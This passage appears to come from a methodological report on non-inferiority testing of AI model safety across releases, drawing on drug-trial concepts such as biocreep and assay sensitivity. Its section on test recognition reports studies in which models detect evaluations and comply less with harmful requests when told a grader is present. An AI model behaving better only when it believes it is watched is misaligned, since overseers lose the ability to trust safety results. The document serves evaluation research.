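**Prompts collected from the reference's failures.** The FDA warns that a trial favours the new drug if many of its patients have already failed to respond to the old one. Safety testers often build their test sets from prompts that made an earlier model misbehave. If that model is the reference, the test concentrates on the reference's weaknesses and leaves out the candidate's. Testers should look for failures in both models with equal effort, or use prompts collected without regard to how either model responds.

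**Leaked prompts.** Test prompts that appear online can end up in a model's training data, sometimes with good answers attached. The candidate is newer, so it is more likely to have been trained on them. Suppose its harm rate is 2.8% on unfamiliar prompts, but 30% of the test prompts have leaked and it handles all of those safely. Its measured rate is then 1.96%, slightly below the reference's 2%. Developers can keep some prompts private and write new ones after training ends. If the candidate does well against the reference only on the old prompts, a leak is a likely explanation.

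**Judges that miss harm.** *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) compared several automated judges with GPT-5. The smallest, a model with 4 billion parameters, gave a mild or passing grade to 44% of the conversations that GPT-5 graded as serious failures. The two largest local judges did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 itself did so for 4% when it graded the same conversations again. A judge that missed 44% of each model's harmful responses would shrink the measured difference between their rates of harm by 44%.

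A separate safety filter applied to both models can mask a difference between them, just as other medicines that patients take during a trial can mask the difference between two drugs. If the filter blocks 90% of harmful responses from either model, a difference of two percentage points in their rates of harmful responses shrinks to 0.2. A test with the filter is right for users who will always have it, but the company also needs a test without it if some customers can switch it off or attackers can bypass it.

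If the test has changed since the reference model was evaluated, the developer has to run both models on the current version rather than compare the candidate's score with the one published for the reference a year earlier. Gautam and colleagues point out that changing the scenarios, the scoring instructions, the judge or even the number of runs creates a new instrument, and Google warns that scores are not comparable across its model cards.

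### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six open-weight models all internally distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could separate the two with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

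In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 open-weight models classify conversations as tests or real use. Of these, 24 did better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Training a model to follow instructions raised its AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, while a model ten times as large scored about 0.07 higher. A candidate often differs from its reference mainly in this kind of training, so the two may well recognise tests at different rates.

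Some models identified a prompt's purpose only from its format. Gemma 2 9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to guessing, on prompts whose format no longer indicated their purpose. Such models could still recognize a developer's safety tests if those tests all have a typical format.

Nayan and colleagues also measured whether such cues change behaviour. They gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, and the models complied with 18.0% on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it added that the situation was real. A sentence of context can therefore change the harm rate by about ten times a half-point margin, although the experiment doesn't show that models generally behave worse when they think nobody is testing them. The effect also varied widely between models, and in Qwen2 7B, describing the situation as hypothetical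 raised compliance by 30 points. A cruder keyword-based scoring method would have hidden most of this, since by that measure compliance stayed between 17% and 18% when either sentence was added.

To see how recognition biases a comparison, write $r$ for the share of test prompts that a model recognises, $u$ for its harm rate on those prompts, and $v$ for its harm rate on the rest. Its measured harm rate is

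$$r\,u + (1-r)\,v$$

Suppose both models give no harmful responses when they recognise a test. The reference recognises 20% of the prompts and has a harm rate of 2% on the others, so it scores 1.6%. The candidate recognises 50% and has a harm rate of 3% on the others, so it scores 1.5%. The candidate looks slightly safer, but if neither model mistakes ordinary use for a test, it will give harmful responses 50% more often in ordinary use. If both models had recognised 50% of the prompts, the candidate would have looked worse, but by only half a percentage point, compared with a full point in ordinary use.

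Some 2026 system cards, the safety reports developers publish with new models, describe signs that a model recognised that it was being tested. For a release decision, the developer also needs to measure this in the reference model, using the same prompts. Asking the models whether they are being tested isn't enough. In the models whose internals Nayan and colleagues examined, classifiers could still separate test prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly after rewording had made the models' own answers less accurate than chance. The study's measures of recognition, behaviour and internal representation were also only weakly related, so a low recognition score doesn't guarantee that behaviour stays the same.

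The developer could drop the prompts that a model recognised as tests, but this resembles leaving out patients who switched treatments in a clinical trial. If the developer drops a different set for each model, the remaining prompts may differ in difficulty. Dropping every prompt that either model recognised keeps the comparison fair, but the remaining prompts are those that look least like tests, and they may cover a narrow range of harms. It is better to make the whole test resemble ordinary use, for example by replaying past conversations.

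### A model known to be worse

Drug researchers can check assay sensitivity directly by adding a placebo group to a trial that compares a new drug with an old one. If the old drug beats the placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials, the trial could detect a difference. The European Medicines Agency considers this three-arm design the best scientifically but often hard to justify ethically, because some patients go without an effective treatment.

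When a study tests whether a drug causes a particular harm, the FDA says it should ordinarily include a treatment known to cause that harm. For example, some drugs lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat visible on an electrocardiogram, which can lead to dangerous heart rhythms. Heart safety studies of new drugs routinely include a drug known to lengthen the interval, most commonly the antibiotic moxifloxacin, which is also given to volunteers. If the study doesn't detect moxifloxacin's effect, finding no effect from the new drug is weak evidence that the new drug has none.

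The closest equivalent to a placebo group for AI is a version of the reference model without its safeguards. Running this model doesn't leave any patients untreated, but the developer has to keep it away from users. It answers the same prompts as the candidate and reference models, and the graders again don't know which model wrote each answer. If the evaluation does not rank it clearly below the reference model, the candidate's pass is no evidence that the candidate is as safe as the reference.

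Including a less safe model in the evaluation may also make graders more alert. The FDA notes that doctors who know that every patient is taking an active drug tend to read borderline blood pressure results as normal. Graders who know that both models have had safety training may be similarly generous, even if they can't tell which is which.

### Validating a safety score without labelled data

Gautam and colleagues used this kind of check in May 2026 to validate a scoring tool called SimpleAudit. They had in mind a buyer such as a Norwegian public agency, which has to choose between models when no labelled safety test exists for its language and field. In SimpleAudit, one model (the auditor) plays a user and questions the model under test. Another model (the judge) rates each conversation from 0, the most severe failure, to 4, and the tool converts the average into a score out of 100.

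Without correct answers to compare with, they required three things:

- The tool should separate a normal model from a version of similar ability with its refusals removed.
- Scores should depend more on the model under test than on the auditor or the judge.
- Repeated runs should give similar scores.

The evaluation covered three sizes of Qwen3.5, with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, on eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law. The normal and altered versions of each size were run ten times with every combination of auditor and judge in which both were at least as capable as the model under test. With the two strongest local models as auditor and judge, the AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00, so a randomly chosen run of the normal version outscored a randomly chosen run of the altered one at least 89% of the time.

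The model under test also had the largest influence on the scores. Its effect was 0.52, compared with 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how much of the variation in scores each factor explains after allowing for the others. The model still had the largest influence in an analysis of only the normal versions, but by a smaller margin.

The evidence that averaging repeated runs gives a stable score is weaker than it looks. Gautam and colleagues report that a normal model's score from a single run was typically 8.3 points away from its ten-run average, and that the gap fell to 0.9 points when nine runs were averaged. But those nine runs were also part of the ten-run average, so the two averages could hardly differ much. If the runs are independent, a scenario's ten-run average would typically be almost 3 points away from its long-run value.

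An evaluation can also be too hard. When GPT-5 acted as the auditor, it made even the normal models fail so often that the differences between their scores disappeared. A strong auditor is useful for finding weaknesses but may be a poor choice for comparing models.

In a trial purchase decision, Gautam and colleagues compared two families of open models, Borealis and Gemma 3, on 36 scenarios. Borealis scored higher at all four sizes, by 0.8 to 14.2 points, but at three sizes it had more of the most severe failures in scenarios about language. They don't claim that any of these scores prove a model safe in real public services. They also haven't yet tested their three requirements on deliberately broken scoring tools, so it's unclear how reliably the requirements would reject a bad tool.

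### Detecting a loss the size of the margin

A model without refusals is much less safe than any candidate a company is likely to consider. In the earlier example, the version without safeguards had a harm rate of 40% and the reference had 2%, a difference 76 times the half-point margin. Even a very poor judge that caught only one harmful response in five would detect this difference, measuring 8% against 0.4%. But if a candidate's true harm rate were 3.5%, the same judge would measure 0.7%, an increase of only 0.3 points. With enough prompts, the candidate would pass even though its true increase is three times the margin.

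The FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026) addresses this problem in heart studies. An increase of about 5 milliseconds in the QT interval concerns regulators, so a study must be able to detect an effect of that size. Moxifloxacin, a drug used to check this, usually adds 10 milliseconds or more, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *TQT Study Assay Sensitivity*. If its effect is too large, a study could detect it and still miss an increase of 5 milliseconds. Researchers can then look at the times when moxifloxacin's effect is weaker, or choose a drug whose usual effect is close to 5 milliseconds.

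An AI developer could make a comparator that is worse by a chosen amount. The developer could run the reference again on all 8,400 prompts in the earlier example, then replace its responses to about 110 randomly chosen prompts with those of the version without safeguards. This mixture's harm rate would be higher than the reference's by about half a point, which is the margin. A sound evaluation should pass it only about 2.5% of the time. The developer could also make mixtures that are one and two points worse and check whether the measured difference increases by the same amounts. If the evaluation consistently measures a true difference of two points as 1.2, it detects only 60% of the difference, and the developer should tighten a half-point margin to 0.3.

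These mixtures mainly contain blatant failures, so they can't show whether a judge would notice subtler ones. To test that, a developer needs a model with a subtler fault, such as one trained on slightly wrong medical advice, and specialists to confirm how often its answers are harmful. The mixtures also can't show whether a candidate behaves better during tests, because a model without safeguards gives harmful responses whether or not it recognises a test. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that SimpleAudit has no protection against test recognition. A developer could check whether an evaluation has this weakness by running it on a model trained to behave well on prompts that look like tests and badly on others. If that model passes, the candidate could also have passed by recognising the test.

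## How small permitted losses add up across releases

Biocreep can occur even if every test gives a correct result. Suppose a company accepts model B because it is non-inferior to model A, and later accepts model C because it is non-inferior to B. Nobody compares C with A, and C can be worse than A by almost twice the margin.

*A victim of its own progress*, a paper on trials of drugs that prevent migraine, describes the same A, B, C chain and considers it a real risk for these drugs, because companies have produced several of one class with similar but not identical effects. Heart devices may be a closer parallel to AI models, since manufacturers release new generations of them. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, warns of biocreep if each generation of stents or valves only has to be non-inferior to the previous one. Trials of these devices often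 had relative margins above 1.5, even though many of the new devices had no clear advantage to make up for a loss.

### How far the harm rate can rise

If each of $k$ accepted releases loses at most the margin $M$, the total loss is at most $kM$. With a ratio margin $R$, the losses multiply, so the harm rate can reach $R^k$ times its starting value. Ten releases with a ratio margin of 1.3 could multiply the harm rate by about 13.8. A ratio margin of 1.3 is not unusual. The FDA used it for diabetes drugs, and *Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials* (Soonawala, Middelburg and colleagues, 2010) found a median margin of 1.31 in published trials.

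The next table starts from a harm rate of 1%:

| Accepted releases | Each loses 0.25 points | Each loses 0.5 points | Each raises the rate by a factor of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 1.75% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 2.25% | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 6.0% | 13.8% |

The ratio margin is stricter than the half-point margin at first, but by the fifth release it has allowed a larger total increase, because each 30% rise starts from a higher rate. Requiring every candidate to meet both margins would limit the rate to about 5.7% after ten releases.

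The last two columns are worst cases. A model that is worse than the reference by the whole margin passes only 2.5% of the time, so ten such models are extremely unlikely to pass in a row. Smaller losses are much more likely to accumulate. If the margin is half a percentage point and each of ten accepted releases is worse than the one before by half the margin, the harm rate rises from 1% to 3.5%, which is 25,000 extra harmful responses per million.

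### How often a small loss passes

A candidate passes if $\hat d + 1.96 \times SE < M$. If the true loss is a share $f$ of the margin, the observed difference $\hat d$ varies around $fM$, and the chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \Phi\!\left((1-f)\,\frac{M}{SE} - 1.96\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the share of a normal distribution below a value.

In a test with 90% power for equal models, the margin divided by the standard error, $M/SE$, is 1.96 + 1.28, or 3.24. A candidate that is worse than the reference by half the margin passes with probability $\Phi(1.62 - 1.96)$, or about 37%. Using four times as many prompts halves the standard error and doubles $M/SE$ to 6.48. The same candidate then passes with probability $\Phi(3.24 - 1.96)$, or 90%.

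If 1% of prompts are discordant and the margin is half a point, these tests need about 4,200 and 16,800 prompts:

| True loss | Chance of passing with 4,200 prompts | Chance of passing with 16,800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 0.125 points | 68% | 99.8% |
| 0.25 points | 37% | 90% |
| 0.375 points | 13% | 37% |
| 0.5 points (the margin) | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.625 points | 0.3% | 0.02% |

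More data therefore makes the test better at stopping losses beyond the margin but worse at stopping losses within it. A candidate passes the smaller test only if its observed loss is below about 0.20 points, because the company has to allow for chance error. The larger test has less chance error, so its cut-off is about 0.35 points. A candidate with a true loss of 0.25 points would probably fail the smaller test and pass the larger one. A very large test would pass nearly every candidate with a true loss inside the margin and fail nearly all the others.

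That is how a non-inferiority test should work, since the company has already decided to accept a loss inside the margin. But it made that decision about one release. To use the extra data against biocreep, it also has to narrow the margin. With 16,800 prompts, it could halve the margin to 0.25 points and still pass an equally safe model 90% of the time, while a model 0.25 points worse would pass only 2.5% of the time.

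These figures are based on a fixed standard error. As the harm rate rises, the two models will usually disagree on more prompts, which would raise the standard error and make the test somewhat harder for later candidates to pass unless the company added prompts.

The smaller test also makes the drift hard to see in published results. Every candidate that passes it has a 95% confidence interval that includes zero, so the company could truthfully announce ten times that its new model was not significantly worse than the last one. Adding up the ten observed differences would understate the loss. A candidate that is truly 0.25 points worse passes only if the test underestimates its loss, so the observed losses of those that pass average about 0.09 points. Ten of them add up to 0.9 points, while the true total is 2.5. The larger test lets more of these slightly worse models through, but their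 observed losses would add up to about 2.35 points and most of the intervals would exclude zero, so readers could see that the models were worse.

### Simulated chains of drug trials

*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated chains of eleven trials to find out how often biocreep leads regulators to approve a useless drug. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo, and patients on the placebo had the outcome, such as death, at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. Each of the other ten compared a new drug with the current standard. To pass, the new drug had to keep at least half of the standard's effect, according to the synthesis method.

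The simulation drew the true effects of the new drugs at random from nine distributions and ran 1,000 chains for each setting. A drug counted as ineffective if the rate on placebo was at most 1.1 times the rate on the drug, and as harmful if patients did worse on the drug than on placebo.

Biocreep was rare as long as each drug worked equally well in every trial (the constancy assumption). The worst results came from small trials, which stopped after 100 events, of new drugs whose average ratio was only 1.17. An ineffective drug was approved in 6.0% of these chains and a harmful one in 1.0%. When the trials ran to 500 events, the figures fell to 1.0% and 0.1%. With a middling average ratio of 1.36, small trials led to the approval of an ineffective drug in 0.6% of chains. At the end of those chains, the median standard drug was exactly as good as the first one.

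The results were worse when drugs stopped working for some patients. In one version, the share of patients the drug class could help fell steadily from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last. Up to 16.3% of chains then approved an ineffective drug, and up to 4.9% approved a harmful one. Larger trials helped less than before, and even with 500 events per trial, up to 10.2% of chains approved an ineffective drug. If the analysts also ignored the uncertainty in the standard drug's estimated effect, the figures reached 48% and 36%.

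An ineffective drug was more likely to be approved later when the first trial had overestimated its own drug's benefit. In one setting with falling benefit, the first drug's estimated ratio averaged about 1.9 in chains that later approved an ineffective drug and 1.7 in the rest, although its true value was at most 1.5. Later trials then relied on this exaggerated estimate. A developer can avoid this particular problem by rerunning the reference model in every comparison.

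In other respects, the simulated drug chains had protections that a chain of model releases may lack. To pass a small trial, a new drug usually had to look better than the standard, because its developers had to show with confidence that it kept half of the standard's effect, which was itself uncertain. A new drug also became the next comparator only if its estimated effect was larger than the old one's. But in the 4,200-prompt test, a model can look almost 0.2 points worse than its predecessor and still pass and become the next reference.

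The synthesis method also carried the uncertainty from every earlier comparison into the next, so each new comparison required more evidence. A developer who uses a fixed margin tests each release without accounting for that earlier uncertainty.

The new drugs' effects also came from a fixed distribution, regardless of how good the current standard was, so if the standard had slipped, the next candidate was likely to be better than it. Everson-Stewart and Emerson also tried a distribution that moved with the standard and was centred slightly below it. In one setting where the share of patients who could benefit was falling, this raised the proportion of chains with an ineffective approval from zero to 23%, even with the correct analysis. The moving distribution seems more realistic for AI models, because developers often build on the data and methods of the previous model, and sometimes on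 the model itself.

In *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials*, Odem-Davis and Fleming (2015) reached the more worrying conclusion that the risk of approving inadequate drugs could be great even when the constancy assumption held. The risk depended on how companies chose the comparator, how wide the margin was, and whether earlier trials had overestimated the comparator's effect. They counted an approval as harmful if the new drug kept too little of the standard drug's effect, even if it was better than a placebo. Their example was pneumonia caught outside hospital, which already has effective antibiotics. They advise using the best available treatment as the comparator.

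Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each pair of researchers counted as a failure. Under the 2010 definition, a drug counted as ineffective only if it had lost about three-quarters of the first drug's effect, measured on the simulation's logarithmic scale. In the middle scenario, only 0.6% of chains had an ineffective drug, but about 5% of approved drugs had lost more than half of the original effect. Each chain had about two newly approved drugs on average, so roughly one chain in ten would have included one that had lost that much. The 2015 definition is the better guide for AI, because a company would be unlikely to defend a release on the grounds that the model is still safer than one with no safeguards.

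Faulty trials speed up the decline. Mo and colleagues describe a chain of four treatments, each 10 percentage points less effective than the one before, tested with a non-inferiority margin of 10 points. If every patient takes the assigned treatment, the first of the four has a 2% chance of being accepted, and the chance that all four are accepted is negligible. If 30% of patients in each group switch to the other treatment, each step passes about half the time, and the fourth treatment has a 7% chance of becoming the standard even though it is 40 points worse than the original. A safety evaluation that measured only 40% of the true difference between two models would have about the same effect.

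### What happened in real trials

If biocreep were common in medicine, treatments that pass non-inferiority trials should be slightly worse than their comparators on average. To check, Soonawala and colleagues pooled 175 comparisons from 170 published trials. They expressed each result as a ratio of risks, with values above 1 favouring the old treatment. The average was 0.994 (95% confidence interval 0.978 to 1.010). For the 130 comparisons in which the new treatment was non-inferior, the average was 0.995 (0.983 to 1.006).

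At the upper end of that second interval, ten replacements in a row would raise the risk by only about 6%, whereas ten losses equal to the median margin would multiply it by about 15. The trials therefore permitted far more decline than the treatments produced. Soonawala and colleagues caution that journals may have been less likely to publish trials in which the new treatment did badly.

Trial registers reduce this problem because researchers register a trial before they know its result. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, searched for non-inferiority trials registered between 2000 and 2007 and obtained final results for 63 of 74 completed studies. To their surprise, the new treatments were slightly better on average. They concluded that a decline was "not imminent, at least on average", but warned that individual treatments that were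 worse could still gain approval.

Both surveys measured single steps in many different diseases, while other studies looked for actual chains. GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010), a report by the US Congress's audit office, covered 175 applications for new drugs, of which the FDA had approved 18 mainly on evidence from non-inferiority trials. GAO found no signs of biocreep in those trials, according to FDA Law Blog's *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies* (2010). It also found that the FDA had become stricter about when companies could use such trials and how it reviewed them, so the result comes from a time when the regulator was watching for the problem. Komorowski, Bai and colleagues, in *Secondary Analysis of a Systematic Review*, examined 32 trials of antifungal drugs and judged the risk of erosion to be uncommon, though the sample was small and many of the trials had a risk of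 bias.

Trials of reduced treatment, which test a weaker version of the old treatment such as a lower dose or a shorter course, are an exception. Of 182 non-inferiority comparisons that leading medical journals published between 2011 and 2016, 36 were of this kind. The full treatment did better in 78% of these, and the established treatment did better in 40% of the others. On average, reduced treatment raised the risk of a bad outcome by 2.5 percentage points, while other new treatments lowered it by 0.7 points. More than half of the reduced treatments still counted as non-inferior or superior. If doctors adopted one and researchers then tested a further reduction against it, the losses could accumulate.

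The difference suggests that the lack of an average decline was due more to the treatments researchers chose to test than to the margins. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) estimated how much the margins contribute by using the margins and sample sizes of 174 real trials to simulate different mixtures of better and worse treatments.

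When 69% of the new treatments were truly worse than the old ones, an average of 52% of those that passed the trials were also worse. When 84% were worse, 68% of those that passed were. The trials filtered out some of the worse treatments, but the quality of the approved treatments still depended on the quality of the candidates. Treatments with even tiny losses count as worse, so these percentages don't show how fast patients' outcomes would decline.

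### Whether AI models are likely to drift

The reassuring results from medicine apply to AI only if developers' candidates are more like ordinary new drugs than reduced doses. Once a drug company has chosen a molecule, it usually can't make the drug slightly less effective in exchange for some other benefit. An AI developer can adjust the balance between harm and usefulness in training, for example by making the model refuse fewer requests, and can measure the result on development prompts within hours. If the release rule rewards gains in usefulness and allows a half-point loss of safety, training teams have a reason to use part of that allowance in every release. They can do this without bad intentions, just by keeping the changes that raise usefulness scores and leave the harm rate inside the margin.

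AI models are also released far more often than drugs are approved. OpenAI's replay study covered four successive releases in about seven months, and at that pace ten replacements would take about two years. Medical software raises a similar concern because its makers can update it often. *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning‐based software as a medical device* examines biocreep in such updates.

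A developer usually chooses both the candidate and the reference. When a developer compares each model with its immediate predecessor, or with another recent model as Google does for Gemini, the standard falls whenever safety does. If several older models are available, the least safe is the easiest to match. Everson-Stewart and Emerson found that choosing the comparator with the easiest path to approval hardly changed their results. In their simulation, however, each new drug had to keep half of an effect measured against placebo, so a weaker comparator also allowed a smaller loss. A fixed half-point margin does not shrink when the reference is weaker, so a reference with a harm rate of 2% lets through a worse model than a reference with a rate of 1%.

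Retries also raise the chance of passing. A model that is worse than the reference by half the margin has a 37% chance of passing one test with 4,200 prompts, but a 75% chance of passing at least one of three, even if each test uses new prompts. Retesting does no harm if the developer has repaired the model, since a repaired model should pass more often. The risk comes from retesting after minor changes that don't affect the harm rate.

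Developers also look for ways to make models refuse dangerous requests and resist manipulation, and one good method could undo several small losses at once. If nine releases each add 0.25 percentage points to the harm rate, raising it from 1% to 3.25%, a method that halves the rate would bring it down to about 1.6%. Rates can also change by a factor of 1.5 or more between releases, as in OpenAI's replay study, and swings that large could easily hide a small, steady drift in either direction.

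Which of the two forces is stronger depends on the candidates a developer submits. Suppose the candidates average 0.1 points less safe than the reference, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points. In the test with 4,200 prompts, about 63% of them pass. Those that pass average 0.03 points safer than the reference, because the test rejects most of the bad ones. With 16,800 prompts, about 83% pass, and they average 0.03 points less safe than the reference. In this case, safety slowly improves across releases with the smaller test but slowly declines with the larger one, because the larger test passes more of the candidates with small losses.

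Now suppose the developer tunes its candidates to lose about half the margin, so that they average 0.25 points worse with a standard deviation of only 0.1. Few good candidates are then available for the smaller test to select, and those that pass still lose about 0.2 points each. Ten releases would add about 2 points to the harm rate.

Safety improvements can offset this drift, but a rule that compares each model only with the previous one does not preserve them. If one release cuts the harm rate from 2% to 1%, the next four can each raise it by 0.25 percentage points, bringing it back to 2%, while each is truly non-inferior to its predecessor.

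## Release policies that limit accumulated losses

A company can protect its safety gains by choosing its reference model differently or by limiting the total loss across releases. Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon compare such policies for medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning‐based software as a medical device*, first posted in 2019. One of their examples is a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist.

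At the time, the FDA approved only "locked" algorithms, which could not change once on sale, and reviewed every update separately. In 2019 it proposed letting companies agree on a checking procedure in advance and then release updates without asking again. The proposal did not specify a procedure. Feng, Emerson and Simon wanted one that would let good updates through without allowing biocreep.

In one study, a developer proposes a new version of its software at regular intervals and can use every earlier decision when designing the next one. A standing policy tests each version on newly collected patient data. The policy can approve the version or keep collecting data, and it drops the version if it has not approved it by a deadline. A new version is acceptable compared with an earlier one if it is non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one.

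### Four approval policies

The Reset policy compares each new version with the latest approved one, like an AI developer comparing each model with its predecessor. The Baseline policy compares each new version with the first approved one. Both use a 5% error rate for each proposal. According to the study, a manufacturer could defend Baseline by arguing that the law only requires its product to be better than no such software.

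BAC, short for "bad approval count", compares each new version with every version approved so far and counts the approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any of them. A slow decline therefore leads to a bad approval even when each step is small, because the newest version will eventually be unacceptable compared with an early one. BAC limits the expected number of bad approvals in a moving window of time. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 per 15 time steps.

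BABR, for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", makes the same comparisons but allows more errors to a developer that has recently proved an improvement.

### Ordered tests and an error budget

BAC may have to run many tests for one proposal. It tests the proposal against each approved version, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. The proposal has to pass all of these tests, as with tests for several kinds of harm, so BAC can run each one at the proposal's full error rate. If BAC approves another version while the proposal is still waiting for data, the proposal has to pass a test against that version too.

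The expected number of bad approvals is at most the sum of the error rates, so BAC treats the limit as a budget. If $\alpha_i$ is the error rate for proposal $i$, the rule is

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{window}} \alpha_i \le 0.2$$

A developer that proposes one version per time step and divides the budget evenly can test each version at a significance level of about 1.3%, compared with 5% under Reset. When a test drops out of the window, the developer can use its share of the budget again. With an infinite window, this would never happen, and the developer would eventually be unable to release even excellent updates. But a finite window can't limit errors indefinitely, so Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest that experts also carry out a full review every couple of years.

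Under BABR, an approved version becomes a benchmark if it proves superior to the previous benchmark. With $B$ new benchmarks in the window, the rule becomes

$$\frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{window}} \alpha_i}{1+B} \le 0.2$$

One new benchmark therefore doubles the budget. A similar rule would limit the rate of false benchmarks. The study counts benchmarks rather than approvals because a developer could collect approvals by alternating between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other.

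*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes a rule without this safeguard, for AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and workflows. The rule's error allowance grows with every accepted update, whether or not the update is an improvement. The rule compares each update only with the latest accepted version and limits the share of accepted updates that lose more than a set tolerance. Losses within the tolerance can still add up, and the paper's formula for the agent's guaranteed gain subtracts them.

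Over 30 rounds with a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the largest drop in an agent's score averaged 0.05 points under the new rule, compared with almost 5 points under a rule that accepted every update with a higher validation score. But about 97% of the updates the new rule accepted were improvements, so the experiments don't show what would happen if a developer used part of the tolerance every time.

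Budgets can also be too strict. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) limits the chance of ever accepting an update that brings no improvement. When Gao and colleagues tried two versions of this method, one accepted no updates and the other accepted three across all their runs.

### What the policies did in simulations

Feng, Emerson and Simon ran each simulation 50 times. The software had to tell ill patients from healthy ones, with a margin of 0.05 on both sensitivity and specificity. In one simulation, each proposal was 0.025 worse than the current version on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. Two approvals therefore left the software 0.0125 worse on both. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 time steps and then alternated between decline and improvement every 10 steps.

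| Policy | Steady decline: updates approved | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Alternating: updates approved | Alternating: average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 0.788 | 0 | 0.697 |
| Reset | 8.9 | 0.715 | 2.7 | 0.791 |
| Baseline | 1.2 | 0.779 | 42.4 | 0.766 |
| BAC | 1.0 | 0.778 | 1.9 | 0.787 |
| BABR | 0.9 | 0.777 | 1.9 | 0.787 |

Specificity followed the same pattern. In the steady decline, Reset approved about nine updates and lost about seven points on each measure, while the other policies approved about one update and lost about one point.

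When the proposals alternated, Baseline did worst of the four. Once the software had improved, many later versions were still better than the first, so Baseline approved them even when they were much worse than the version in use. Its average sensitivity was hardly better than the 0.762 from approving everything. Reset had the highest average because its 5% error rate let it adopt improvements sooner.

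Reset therefore worked when a developer's good and bad versions differed clearly, but failed when each version gave up a little on one measure to gain on another. An AI developer that gives up some safety, within the margin, to gain usefulness is closer to the second case.

The stricter policies make users wait longer for improvements. When the developer retrained its software on a growing set of patient data, every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity above 0.95. But average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.825 under BAC, 0.840 under Reset and 0.922 when every update was approved. When every proposal was a large improvement, BABR regained some of its budget and averaged 0.757, slightly above BAC's 0.753 but below Reset's 0.771.

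### When conditions change

BAC and BABR assume that the patient population stays broadly the same. They still worked when conditions changed, as long as the versions kept the same ranking. When the ranking kept changing, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for software that was never updated, because it approved versions that only looked better for a while.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) limits accumulated losses by allowing the software to withhold a prediction for a fixed penalty. The method runs several approval strategies side by side, from approving everything to never predicting, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. If conditions don't change too sharply between time steps, the average loss from wrong or withheld predictions stays below the fixed penalty plus a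 margin.

In four simulations, a version with 12 strategies did at least as well as the best single strategy, although the best one differed between simulations. Feng also tested the method on intensive care records from 2009 to 2019, predicting which patients would die in hospital. The average loss of a model that never changed rose from 0.08 to 0.10, which was also the loss assigned to declining to predict. The new method kept its average loss at about 0.08. Approving every update did slightly better, at 0.075, but offered no protection against bad updates.

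Biocreep can't push the average loss past this limit, because the limit doesn't depend on any earlier version. However, the method needs prompt and reliable feedback. Hospitals have this for patient deaths, but a company rarely finds out whether a chatbot's advice hurt someone.

### When developers reuse test data

All four policies also need new data for each test. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer that tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases. The starting model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. Whenever a change passed, the developer went further in the same direction. With a 10% error rate for each test and no correction for reuse, at least one worse model passed in 75% of runs. By the end, the tests indicated that the model's AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had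 fallen by 0.025 on average.

Feng and colleagues' remedy is to tell the developer only whether each change passed. If the developer makes 15 proposals, at most 32,767 different sequences of passes and failures can lead to a test, and statisticians can correct for all of them. A standard correction is very strict, so Feng and colleagues transfer the error allowance of each approved change to later tests. In a simulation with 800 cases and mostly good proposals, this raised the average number of approvals from two to between 4.5 and 5.5.

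*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) describes another correction, for AI agents that repeatedly test themselves on one benchmark. Without it, as many as 20.7% of accepted changes brought no real improvement. The correction reduced that share to zero, with almost no loss in final performance.

Testing each release on new data is simpler when a company can produce it. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, tested AI agents that analyse drug studies and keep changing their own methods. The agents were supposed to reach a false positive conclusion at most 5% of the time. With no checks, the rate reached 9.8%. When new versions had to pass a fixed benchmark, some with rates above 5% still got through in 4 of 20 runs, but none did when they were tested on newly simulated studies. A company could similarly write a new set of safety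 prompts for every release from the same instructions, and tell the training team only whether the candidate passed.

### Simpler rules for AI releases

An AI company that releases a few models a year could use a simpler rule, such as comparing every release with a fixed reference or keeping a budget for the total loss. Zhang and colleagues suggest these options and warn that their own non-inferiority rule covers only one release, but they tested neither option.

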